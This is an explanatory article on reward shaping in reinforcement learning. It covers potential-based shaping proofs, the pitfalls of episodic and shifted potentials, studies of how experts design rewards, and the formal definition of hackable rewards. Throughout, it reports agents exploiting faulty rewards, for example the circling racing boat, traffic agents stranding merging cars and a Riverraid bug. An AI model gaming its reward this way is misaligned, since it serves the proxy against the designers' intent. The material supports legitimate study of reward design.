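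Papers rarely present successful shaping as a result, and usually give it only a few lines in the description of a method. Popov and colleagues' paper is widely known for the flipped brick, but their final agents stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. Klissarov and colleagues report an exploit in only one of their five NetHack tasks. In two of the others, which required reaching the third or fourth level, agents with the language model's reward made real progress, while agents trained on the task reward alone never succeeded.

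Failures also go unreported. Popov and colleagues describe all three of theirs in a single sentence, and a team that corrects its reward before publishing has little reason to mention the earlier version. Other failures may go unnoticed. In one case, a 30% success rate on a task on which every earlier method had failed looked like a breakthrough until someone watched the agent play. These omissions bias the record in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which bias is larger.

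Stories also change as people repeat them. *Examples of AI’s behaving badly* says the bicycle rides in "tiny circles", but the actual circles were 40 to 100 metres across. In another popular story, a neural network meant to recognise tanks in photographs learned to recognise the time of day instead. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that this probably never happened. The bicycle, boat, Lego and NetHack cases are more reliable because the people who ran those experiments described them in print.

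The closest figure to a rate of exploitation comes from Booth and colleagues, who judged about half of the rewards that people wrote for the food-and-water task to be faulty. But that figure covers one simple task, and it counts faulty rewards, not agents that exploited them. A better estimate would require choosing a sample of projects before anyone knew their outcomes, then observing what each trained agent did.

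## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng and colleagues' rule for removing the gain from going in circles is part of a more general method. The designer assigns each state a number for how promising it is, and the agent's extra reward depends only on how that number changes.

The function that assigns these numbers is the *potential function* Φ. When an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

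F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor the agent already uses. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this reward to the task reward leaves the set of best policies exactly as it was, a property called *policy invariance*. The result holds for any potential function, even a badly wrong one, though tasks that end need some care with the last state.

Klassen's row of positions, again without discounting, shows how this differs from a plain bonus of 3 per forward step. Suppose this corridor has four positions followed by the goal, and the designer gives the positions potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0, with 0 at the goal as well. (Klassen's own potentials are all higher by 9, which produces the same rewards here.)

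| | Task reward only | Plain bonus of 3 | Potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step forward between positions | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Last step, to the goal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Direct route from the start | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Each step back and forward again | −2 | +1 | −2 |

The direct route earns 106 either way, but with potentials, stepping back and then forward again lowers the total by 2, the same as under the task reward.

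### Why the best action stays the best

The proof uses the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action in terms of the actions that can follow it. If Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s when the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, then

Q(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here R is the task reward, "max" selects the best next action a′, and E averages over whatever chance is involved in reaching s′. Klassen's slides give the proof in a few lines of algebra. First subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and take it away again:

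Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

The subtracted Φ(s′) can go inside the maximum because it is the same for every next action. The terms before the maximum are now the task reward plus the shaping reward, and Q − Φ appears on both sides. Writing Q′ for Q − Φ gives

Q′(s, a) = E[ R + F + γ max Q′(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. When γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the equation has only one solution, so Q′ must be the value of each action in the shaped task.

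Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so it cannot change which action has the highest value. At the second position in the corridor, going forward is worth 98 under the task reward and going back is worth 96. The potential there is −6, and subtracting it gives shaped values of 104 and 102. With the plain bonus, going forward is also worth 104, but going back once and then heading for the goal is worth 105.

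Adding up the shaping rewards over a whole attempt leads to the same conclusion. Over N steps, they come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The agent gains the potential of each intermediate state when it arrives and loses it, with the same weight, when it leaves, so the two cancel. If the task never ends and γ is below 1, the term for the last state shrinks to zero. Every policy then loses the same amount, the potential of the first state, which the agent did not choose. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this with potential energy in physics, where the change over a journey depends only on where it starts and ends.

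Because the sum is the same for every policy, shaping also preserves the ranking of all the other policies. A policy whose return is within 1 point of the best on the shaped task is also within 1 point of the best on the original task. This is useful because training rarely reaches the best policy.

### When other extra rewards are safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any extra reward that is not potential-based, there is some environment and some task reward for which it leads to a worse policy. Such a reward can be harmless in other tasks, but a designer who does not know how actions change the state can be certain that an extra reward is safe only if it is potential-based.

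In the corridor, for example, a plain bonus of 0.5 per forward step is harmless because stepping back and forward again still reduces the total reward by 1.5. Any bonus below 2 is also harmless, but the designer can rely on this only if she knows that each step carries a penalty of 1 in both directions. If steps had no penalty, a bonus of 0.5 would be enough to keep the agent going back and forth forever.

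Some knowledge of the environment gives the designer no extra freedom to change the reward. The original converse assumed that any state might follow any other, but Jenner and colleagues proved that it still holds when the designer can rule out some moves, such as a robot jumping across a room. Their proof requires that wherever two different states could come next, the agent might be able to choose between them by its action. The designer gains more freedom if she knows the task in full. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) identified all the reward changes that preserve the best policies of a given task. However, a designer who knows that much about a task may not need a hint to solve it.

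### Shaping as a first guess about values

For one common family of learning algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the initial Q-values. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves this for Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated Q-value for every action in every state. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate for the action it took part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the highest estimate in the next state.

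Wiewiora compares two such learners. One receives the shaping rewards. The other receives only the task reward, but starts with each state's potential added to its estimates for that state. If both have the same experiences, they make the same adjustments to their estimates. Suppose the first learner's estimates all start at zero, and each learner takes the first step along the corridor. The first receives a shaped reward of 2, so its estimate was too low by 2. The second receives −1 but moves from a state with an estimate of −9 to one with an estimate of −6, so its estimate was also too low by 2 (−1 − 6 + 9 = 2).

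Throughout learning, the two tables differ by exactly Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most learners choose actions by comparing their estimates, so the two behave identically. The equivalence also holds for Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, and for other methods that update one estimate from the next. For tasks with a manageable number of separate states, Wiewiora advises filling in the table with the potentials and leaving the reward unchanged.

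A potential is a first guess at each state's value, which the agent gradually corrects with experience. A wrong guess does no permanent damage as long as the agent keeps trying every action, but the theorem doesn't limit how long the correction takes.

The ideal guess is the true value of each state, which is 97, 98, 99 and 100 for the four corridor positions. With these values as potentials and a potential of 0 at the goal, every forward step earns exactly 0, including the last. Every step back earns −2, so the agent can recognise a mistake immediately, even if it has never seen the goal.

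A much cruder potential is enough to open the 20-step lock. Suppose the designer sets the potential to 0.05 times the number of correct presses so far, and to 0 once the attempt ends. The agent then earns 0.05 for a correct press and loses everything it has earned in that attempt for a wrong one. A Q-learner would open the lock after about ten failures on average if it starts with all its estimates at zero, always takes the action with the higher estimate and breaks ties at random. Random pressing takes about a million attempts.

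A poor potential can have the opposite effect. Wiewiora points out that when estimates start below their true values, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions just to find the goal once. Starting too high is safer, because the search then takes only polynomial time in deterministic environments. On a hard exploration problem, an agent that needs exponential time to find the goal will in practice never find it, so it helps little that the optimal policy stays the same. The lecture slides *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) give that unchanged policy as the reason the damage from a terrible potential is limited.

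### Attempts that end in different places

Most training consists of attempts that end when the agent finishes or time runs out. The term γᴺΦ(last state) then does not shrink to zero, so an agent that can influence where an attempt ends can earn more by ending in a state with high potential.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which an episode can end in two ways. The first ending has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The second has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. From a state with a potential of 0, the shaped reward is 100 + 10γ for reaching the first ending and 1,000γ for reaching the second. When γ is 0.99, these are 109.9 and 990, so the agent learns to prefer the ending with no task reward. The same happens for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

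Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward for the final step. This does not solve the problem, because the same difference in potential can occur one step before the end. He later solved it by setting the potential to zero in whatever state an attempt ends. The final shaping reward then subtracts the potential the agent has built up, and the two endings are worth 0 and 100 again. If a time limit cuts an attempt short, the state where it stops also counts as having zero potential, but that state keeps its usual potential in attempts that continue past it.

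*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) argues that this correction deprives the agent of lasting guidance toward the goal, because with zero potentials at the end of an episode, the agent cannot estimate its distance from the goal by comparing returns. The paper's method keeps non-zero potentials at the end, which may change the best policy, and uses a further procedure to recover the original one.

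On the lock, an attempt that fails at the third press earns 0.10 and then loses it, while one that fails at the twentieth earns 0.95 and then loses it. Both total zero, as they did without shaping. The Q-learner still benefits because it learns from each reward separately, but a method that compares only the totals of whole attempts, as the usual form of GRPO does for language models, would gain nothing from this potential.

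### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential function during training, either by hand or automatically. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the agent can settle before the potential does, contrary to what some researchers had believed. When the agent leaves a state, the training program only has to subtract the same potential that it added when the agent arrived. If a state had a potential of 5 on arrival and the designer has since raised it to 8, the program must still subtract 5. The potentials in between then cancel as before.

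Devlin and Kudenko tested this with deliberately unhelpful potentials. Their agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, and every state it entered received a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another version, the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal. In both cases, the agent still learned the 41-step route, though more slowly than an agent without shaping. The maze was a fairly gentle test, because the unshaped agent could also solve it. The result confirms that a bad, constantly changing potential does not change the best policy, but it does not show that an agent could still learn that policy in a task where rewards are hard to find.

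Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds for these potentials, because the initial value table can't include changes made later in training. This makes them useful for hints that improve with experience. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on Devlin and Kudenko's result to keep refining its potential function throughout training. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends potentials to the agent's history, and other work extends them to individual actions. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that with action potentials, the agent must add the potential back to its learned values when choosing an action, because shaping no longer lowers all the values in a state equally.

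In the theorem's counterpart for several agents learning together, potential-based shaping preserves the set of *Nash equilibria*, the outcomes in which no agent could do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Shaping can still change how likely the agents are to reach each equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko used a game in which two agents can settle for a safe reward of 5 or try to coordinate, earning 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they do not. Both the safe outcome and successful coordination are equilibria. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate less than 10% of the time. With random potentials they learned to coordinate more often, apparently because the shaping changed how they explored. They never settled on the outcome worth −10, even when the potentials favoured it.

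### Adding a constant to every potential

Adding the same number to every state's potential does not change the ranking of states, but it can determine whether an agent learns at all. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Q-learners to cross a 25 × 25 grid, using each state's true value as its potential, which is the best potential possible. When the agent's estimates started at 0, it learned quickly. When they started at 1 or −1, it had not learned the task after 100,000 steps.

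With a perfect potential, the right action in each state is worth exactly 0 and the wrong ones slightly less. If all estimates start at −1, the estimate for the first action the agent tries rises above the others even if that action is wrong, so the agent keeps choosing it. If they start at 1, the estimate for each action falls after the agent tries it, and the agent has to try them all many times to find the one whose estimate falls least.

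Starting estimates are hard to control in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead of choosing better estimates. Adding a constant c to every potential adds (γ − 1)c to the shaping reward for each ordinary step. With γ at 0.95, lowering all the potentials by 20 raises the reward for each of these steps by 1, which cancels a task penalty of 1 per step. In a grid task with a reward only for reaching the goal, agents learned the best route within 250,000 steps only when the shift matched their starting estimates.

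But the potential at the end of an attempt has to stay at zero, so the same shift adds 20 to the reward for the last step of any attempt, whether the agent reached the goal or ran out of time. In the version of the grid with a penalty of 1 per step, some agents learned very quickly, while others got stuck returning to the place where the time limit had once cut them off. With unlimited training, the stuck agents would eventually have found the goal often enough to recover, as the theorem guarantees.

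Müller and Kudenko also tested shifts on agents that use neural networks. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out of a valley, and the agent receives a reward of −1 per step. They used the car's speed as the potential. Of the shifts they tried, only adding 0 or 1 to each step's reward produced agents that reliably solved the task, and adding 1 worked best, as the calculation predicts.

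Discounting causes a related problem when each step changes the potential only slightly. With γ at 0.99, moving from a potential of 50 to one of 50.4 earns about −0.1, so the agent is penalized for making progress. When potentials are negative, the agent can be rewarded for losing ground, as moving from −50 to −50.4 earns about 0.1. The best policy is still unaffected because these rewards cancel over a whole attempt, but early in training many of them favor the wrong actions.

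### A comparison on a running robot

Most tests of potential-based shaping have used grids or other small problems. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared it with ordinary shaping on a simulated humanoid robot that had to run and turn at commanded speeds. The basic reward covered speed and turning, with penalties for problems such as jerky movement and falling. The hints were extra rewards for an upright body, a body height near 0.60 m and well-aligned legs. One version added these rewards directly at every step, and the other used them as potentials. They ran each version ten times, along with a version without hints, and compared all three on the basic reward alone.

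The robot made 100 decisions per second, so its potentials changed very little from one step to the next. Jeon and colleagues found that discounting the potentials made learning unstable. They set γ to 1 in the shaping reward while keeping it at 0.99 in the rest of the algorithm, and acknowledge that this technically gives up policy invariance. The loss is small and easy to calculate:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s′)

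The part in square brackets is proper potential-based shaping. What remains is an ordinary bonus, at one hundredth of the potential's weight.

Potential-based shaping hardly sped up learning. All three versions reached similar performance within 1,000 rounds of training, with the potential-based one slightly ahead. Its results varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 without hints.

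The larger difference was in how much the hints affected the finished behaviour. Robots that earned the height reward directly ran at an average body height of 0.596 m, almost exactly the height the designers had picked by hand. With the same reward as a potential, they averaged 0.639 m. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each hint from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, direct shaping was much more sensitive to the changes than potential-based shaping. A large direct reward for staying upright was particularly harmful, because a running body naturally sways and leans into turns. A designer who uses potentials can therefore spend less time adjusting weights, which Jeon and colleagues consider the method's main benefit for robots.

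Without hints, the robots tended to run with their legs turned inwards and often fell in fast turns, and both kinds of shaping corrected this. This need not contradict the theorem, which concerns the best policy, because the robots without hints had probably not found that policy. Jeon and colleagues suspect that turning the legs inwards helped the robots avoid falling early in training and that the gait then persisted. The potentials seem to have steered training away from this gait, towards a policy that scored slightly higher on the basic reward.

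### A wrong task reward stays wrong

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy even when the task reward contains a mistake, so it could not have stopped the racing boat from circling. Suppose a designer gives the agent in the corridor a reward of −1 for every step but forgets to reward it for reaching the goal, and a pit beside the starting position ends the attempt if the agent falls in. The total reward is −1 for stepping into the pit and −4 for walking to the goal, so the best policy is to step into the pit.

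With the potentials from before and 0 at both endings, the pit earns 8 and the goal earns 5. The pit is still ahead by 3, and no other choice of potentials would change that. As Müller and Kudenko note, the incentive to end at the goal has to come from the task reward. Any extra reward that made the agent prefer the goal would change the best policy, so it could not be potential-based. The designer would want to keep such a reward even for a competent agent, which makes it a correction to the task reward rather than a hint.

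## What a shaped reward must get right, and why it is hard to write

A potential-based hint is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged (policy invariance), but it may not shorten training. How much it does depends on how much searching the agent can skip.

Gupta and colleagues worked this out for their algorithm, which combines rough value estimates with bonuses for unfamiliar actions. They write V* for a state's true value, meaning its value when the agent acts as well as possible, and Ṽ for the designer's estimate. They assume that some number β, no smaller than 1, satisfies

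V* ≤ βṼ

in every state. An estimate may therefore be too low, but not by more than a factor of β. A standard exploration bonus is proportional to H/√N, where H is the number of steps in an attempt and N is the number of times the agent has tried the action. Gupta and colleagues replace H with a quantity about the size of βṼ, which makes the bonuses smaller when the estimates are well below H. They also cap the agent's own estimate for each state at βṼ.

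Suppose the agent stands at a junction in a maze. The right passage is worth 0.8 and the left 0.25, and the designer's estimates are 0.6 and 0.2. With β at 1.5, the caps are 0.9 and 0.3. The bonuses almost certainly keep the agent's estimate for the right passage at 0.8 or above, while its estimate for the left soon falls to about 0.3. The agent then stops going left and never has to explore the states it could reach only that way.

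Gupta and colleagues call the remaining states the effective state space. They measure the benefit as a reduction in *regret*, the total return the agent loses during training compared with following the best policy. The main term in their upper bound on regret grows with the square root of the number of remaining states. If the estimates rule out half of a maze, the agent can reach a given average regret per attempt in about half as many attempts.

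A misleading estimate can make the agent waste time or, at worst, miss the solution. β has to cover the worst underestimate anywhere in the maze, so one badly underestimated state raises every cap. If β rises from 1.5 to 3, the cap on the left-hand passage rises to 0.6. The agent can still rule the passage out, but the gap between the cap and 0.8 shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2, and the proven limit on wasted visits rises 25-fold. With β at 5, the agent cannot rule the passage out. If the designer keeps β at 1.5 but her estimate for the right-hand passage is only 0.1, the cap there is 0.15, and the agent permanently chooses the left-hand passage.

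In tests on small mazes, the estimates helped most when corridors led both ways from the start and one of them was useless. They helped much less in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Gupta and colleagues made these estimates by multiplying the true values by random factors. Factors of 1.2 and 1.5 made little difference to learning, but very large ones slowed it. However, a designer working on a real problem would not have the true values to start from.

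Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use a value estimate to shorten the agent's planning horizon instead of the list of places it must search. They call the estimate a heuristic, h, and train the agent with

reward = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′), discount factor = λγ

When λ is 0, the agent looks one step ahead and relies on h for everything after that. When λ is 1, it ignores h and faces the original task. Training moves λ towards 1. With γ at 0.99, rewards matter over roughly 100 steps, and setting λ to 0.5 shortens this to about two.

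Cheng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that loses 1 per step until its tip reaches a target. Their heuristic was mostly the remaining distance to the target. Agents using the method with this heuristic learned quickly, while agents with the plain reward struggled. Agents that received the same heuristic as a potential did even worse than those with the plain reward. Cheng and colleagues say this is because potentials change the scale of the rewards, which interferes with the learning algorithm they used, and because the agent still plans over the full horizon when it no longer needs to. The same heuristic can therefore help or hurt learning, depending on how the algorithm uses it.

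A bad heuristic is harmful while λ is low, because small errors can add up over many steps. With γ at 0.9 and λ at 0.5, the worst-case bound on the loss is about 30 times the largest error in the heuristic h. This loss disappears once λ reaches 1, but the heuristic then no longer helps.

### Does a hint have to rank states correctly?

These results suggest why shaping rewards are hard to write, though every step in the argument has exceptions. A shaping reward helps to the extent that it ranks states in the order of their true values. Knowing that ranking is close to knowing the solution, so a designer who doesn't know the solution will write a simpler ranking. That ranking will be wrong in some places, and an agent that optimises the reward will find them.

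Ranking seems to matter more than accuracy. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a row of ten positions, where a small reward lies near the start on the left and the agent has to accept a penalty on the way to something better on the right. They compared two heuristics, one using the values of a policy that moves at random and the other using the values of a short-sighted policy that goes after the nearby reward. The random policy earns less from the start, but its values rise in the same direction as the true ones. With λ at 0.5, the agent still found the best policy using the random policy's values, but not using the short-sighted policy's values.

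When an action can have several outcomes, the sizes of a heuristic's estimates matter as well as their order. Suppose an agent can move to a state worth 5 or take an even chance between states worth 0 and 8. The gamble is worth 4, so the agent should decline it. A heuristic that values these states at 5, 0 and 20 has them in the right order, but it makes the gamble look worth 10. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the relative order of the states is all that matters, but they prove only that adding the same constant to every estimate changes nothing.

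A correct ranking can also fail because of how the designer turns it into rewards. In the food-and-water task, where a thirsty agent cannot eat, suppose a designer gives 1 for each step when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.8 when it is only hungry, and 0 when it is both. The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step, so it can eat for about ten steps before it has to fetch water. If the food and water are six steps apart, eating and then making the round trip for water earns about 14.8 over 22 steps, or 0.67 per step. An agent that never eats and keeps drinking at the water earns more, about 0.72 per step.

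Booth and colleagues found this kind of mistake when they studied how experts write rewards. The experts tended to judge how good each state and action was on its own, but the learning algorithm adds up rewards over time. The same three numbers would be harmless if they were used as potentials.

The main exception to this first step is that a crude ranking is often good enough. The potential for the 20-step lock only counts correct presses, and a distance is enough for the robot arm. A hint has to point the right way where the agent would otherwise get stuck, but it can be vague elsewhere.

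### Is knowing the ranking the same as knowing the solution?

If the potential of every state is its true value, an agent that can predict the result of each action needs to look only one step ahead. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) call this choice circular for a single task, because it requires the optimal solution to help find that solution. Experiments on shaping often avoid this problem by starting with knowledge a designer would not have. Gupta and colleagues began with the true values. In four of their five main robot tasks, Cheng and colleagues fitted the heuristic to data from policies they had already trained on the same task.

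Their arm task avoids this circularity, because anyone can measure the distance from the arm's tip to a target without knowing which joint movements will bring it there. People can often recognise progress they could not produce themselves, as when a beginner sees that a half-solved jigsaw is further along than a loose pile of pieces.

Distance to the goal works less well as a hint when the agent must first move away from the goal. In a maze, a reward based on straight-line distance to the exit encourages the agent to walk into a dead end beside the exit. In Mountain Car, a distance-based reward discourages the car from backing away from the goal, even when it has to do so to gain speed. A designer can correct such a hint, for example by measuring distance along the maze's corridors, but that requires solving the maze. Useful hints are therefore easiest to write for tasks where apparent progress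 is usually real progress, which are also the tasks where an agent needs hints least.

### How well do designers do in practice?

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* compared published driving rewards without training anything. One imaginary car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and another stays parked. Presumably nobody would choose the crash, but seven of the nine rewards gave it the higher total. In his lecture, Knox explains this with a simple case in which a car earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 for crashing. Its total is 3, while the parked car's is 0.

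The same comparison can show how often a car can crash before staying parked earns more than driving. Suppose a safe 10-kilometre trip earns 10, a crash halfway earns −50, and staying parked earns 0. Five safe trips balance one crash, so driving earns more than staying parked if the car can cover more than 55 km per crash. Even under the strictest of the nine published rewards, driving would earn more for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17, based on a rough estimate of that driver's crash rate. One of the nine came from a racing game, to which road-safety standards do not apply.

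These faults in the rewards do not show that the trained cars sought out crashes. Under most sensible progress rewards, arriving safely still earns more than crashing. The faults matter when the agent must choose between a risky trip and no trip, or when it has not yet learned to drive safely.

Designers find many of their mistakes by watching the agent, and then change the reward. Of 24 experienced practitioners whom Booth and colleagues surveyed, 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and his colleagues had done the same. This may be why the driving papers contain no obvious cases of cars circling for points, since a designer would notice such behaviour and remove it.

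But a designer who works this way also tunes the reward to the algorithm she is testing it on. The 30 experts in Booth and colleagues' food-and-water study each chose a learning algorithm and its settings as well as a reward. Booth and colleagues count a reward as *overfit* if some other reward does worse with the expert's chosen algorithm and settings but better across a wider range of them. By this standard, 68% of the experts overfitted their rewards. If a research team compares two algorithms using such a reward, the comparison favours the algorithm the reward was tuned on.

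A designer can compare attempts on paper before any training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how closely a reward agrees with a person's preferences between sets of attempts. The score depends on those preferences being right, so it cannot reveal a mistake in the reward if the person makes the same mistake.

### Can a simpler reward be safe?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) examined whether a designer can leave details out of a reward without creating an error. They call two rewards *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. If no such change exists, an agent that improves on the simpler reward never does worse on the true one.

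Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If she rewards it only for the attic, the reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to her. If she rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the reward is unhackable. It gives no credit for also cleaning the kitchen, but it never scores a worse set of rooms above a better one.

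That holds only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If it can also act at random, the two rewards rank some of its options in opposite orders. Cleaning only the attic is worth 1 under both rewards. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom half the time is worth 1.5 to the owner but only 0.5 under her simpler reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a designer allows all stochastic policies, which can choose actions with any probabilities, two rewards can be unhackable only if all policies score the same under one of them or both give the same ranking of policies. (Their abstract mentions only the first exception.) This is because mixing policies produces a continuous range of behaviour between the best and the worst. If a policy falls at different points on that range under the two rewards, some mixture between those points scores higher than the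 policy under one reward but not under the other. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help, because these sets still contain small continuous ranges.

Skalse and colleagues show that a simpler unhackable reward usually exists if the designer considers only a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that theorem. With only two policies, for example, any reward that distinguishes them must either agree with the true reward's ranking or reverse it.

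The exception for identical rankings is the important one for shaping because potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies. A reward shaped this way is therefore unhackable with respect to the task reward, however bad the potential is. If the designer adds another kind of shaping reward and it changes the ranking, then by the theorem the shaped reward ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order.

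A proxy can be hackable even if training never compares those two policies, or if the difference between them is small. As Skalse and colleagues write, "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They concede that their definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it clearly too restrictive, because a proxy can count as unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true reward apart from its scale. The definition also counts disagreements that hardly matter. For example, a reward for washing dishes gives no credit for solving climate change, but an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to come across a policy that does so.

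### Do agents find the errors?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more. They built nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Each proxy gave a term the wrong weight, measured the wrong thing, or measured the right thing over too small an area. They trained agents on these proxies using neural networks of different sizes, the largest between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and scored the agents on the true reward.

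With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those cases the fall was sudden. In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true aim was to shorten the average journey, but the proxy rewarded average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the merging cars on the slip road, which kept the more numerous cars on the motorway moving fast but left the stopped cars' passengers stranded.

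Pan and colleagues also checked whether the proxies were bad measures of the true reward. In most cases, attempts that scored higher on the proxy also scored higher on the true reward, and this traffic task was the only strongly misleading exception. The correlation was weaker for fully trained agents than for agents early in training. A designer who checks her reward on an agent's early behaviour can therefore find that it works well, though it may fail on the behaviour that training eventually produces.

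Pan and colleagues wrote the proxies to be faulty, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. Some of the failures also depend on whose aims define the true reward. In the insulin task, a doctor might prefer the larger networks' policies because they reduced the patient's health risk, which the proxy measured. They failed only because the true reward was based on the cost of treatment, and they used more insulin.

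More capable agents did not always earn less true reward. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more, although a few agents instead used a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. With another Riverraid proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth flying, larger networks did not reduce the true reward, but longer training eventually did, after an initial rise.

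An agent may therefore finish training before it reaches a flaw, and a designer who stops training in time gets the benefit of the hint without the harm from the error. But she has to anticipate the flaw, which is hard when the change is sudden. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a policy that people had already approved. Every detector did little better than chance on at least one task.

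The best-known success for a hand-written shaped reward is OpenAI Five, which beat the reigning world champions at the team strategy game Dota 2 in April 2019. According to Cheng and colleagues, its games lasted about 20,000 steps on average. Even with γ at 0.999, a reward for winning at the last step would be discounted to about two billionths of its full size at the first step. OpenAI therefore also rewarded signs of progress, such as collecting gold and killing opponents. Gupta and colleagues list the game among the large projects with heavily handcrafted rewards.

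This reward must have ranked some positions wrongly, because a team can be richer than its opponents and about to lose. It worked anyway, probably because gold and kills usually do help a team win. The agents also learned by playing against copies of themselves, so a team that collected gold and neglected winning would tend to lose to one that didn't. The boat in CoastRunners had no such opponent and no reward for finishing. OpenAI Five shows that a shaped reward can contain errors and still produce play better than any human team's, though the policy that earns the most shaped reward may not be the best one for winning. The argument about errors is consistent with this success.

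### Taking the designer out

If people find rankings hard to write, a program might learn one. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, published in June 2026, Müller and Kudenko give a model that can interpret both pictures and text a short description of the goal and pairs of images from the agent's own attempts, and ask which image in each pair is closer to the goal. A small network learns from the answers to score each image. They map that score to a range from 0 to 0.9 and use it as the potential, so it always stays below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

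Müller and Kudenko chose fairly small models, which often judged the images wrongly. Always choosing the first image would have been right 49.5% of the time. In the four tabletop tasks, the model preferred the second image in at least 80% of cases. They compared the resulting potentials with an earlier method that adds the model's learned score directly to the task reward.

| Task | Correct judgements | Used as a potential | Added directly |
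|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 75% | Faster than no hint | Similar gain |
| Turn on a stove burner | 70% | Faster than no hint | Interfered with learning |
| Flip a light switch | 60% | Faster than no hint | Interfered with learning |
| Press a button | 59% | Faster than no hint | Interfered with learning |
| Open a window | 55% | Faster than no hint | Similar gain |
| Open a door | 49% | Slightly better than no hint | Worse than no hint |
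| Open a drawer | 48% | Slightly better than no hint | Worse than no hint |

On the button task, the learned potential beat a hand-written dense reward. The model's judgements were most accurate in the kitchen tasks (the microwave, burner and light switch), but learning was slower and less reliable there, so accuracy does not fully explain how well the agent learned. Those tasks involve a more complicated robot and are harder to explore.

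Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model on the door task with labels of a chosen accuracy. When most labels were wrong, the agents started more slowly than agents without a hint. But even when every label was wrong, they eventually did better, perhaps because any shaping reward made them explore more. This strongly supports the view that crude hints can help, but only on a task that agents sometimes solve by chance. On the 20-step lock, a potential that favoured wrong presses would probably keep the agent from ever opening it.

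Other systems have a language model write the whole reward, without the protection that potentials give. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) checked the rewards that two such systems, Eureka and URDP, produced for 20 tasks with robot hands. About 21% of Eureka's rewards and 13% of URDP's gave the agent no useful signal. Another 10% of Eureka's and 5% of URDP's gave the agent a high reward while it failed the task. Direct counts of how often agents exploit a reward are rare, but these come from the developers of a competing method.

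Adamczyk and colleagues also remove the outside judge, using the agent's own current value estimates, multiplied by a constant η, as the potential. The hint improves as the estimates do. On 40 Atari games, the method raised the score by more than 10% in 21 games and lowered it in six. They chose the best of six values of η separately for each game, so the gains are larger than a designer should expect from a single setting.

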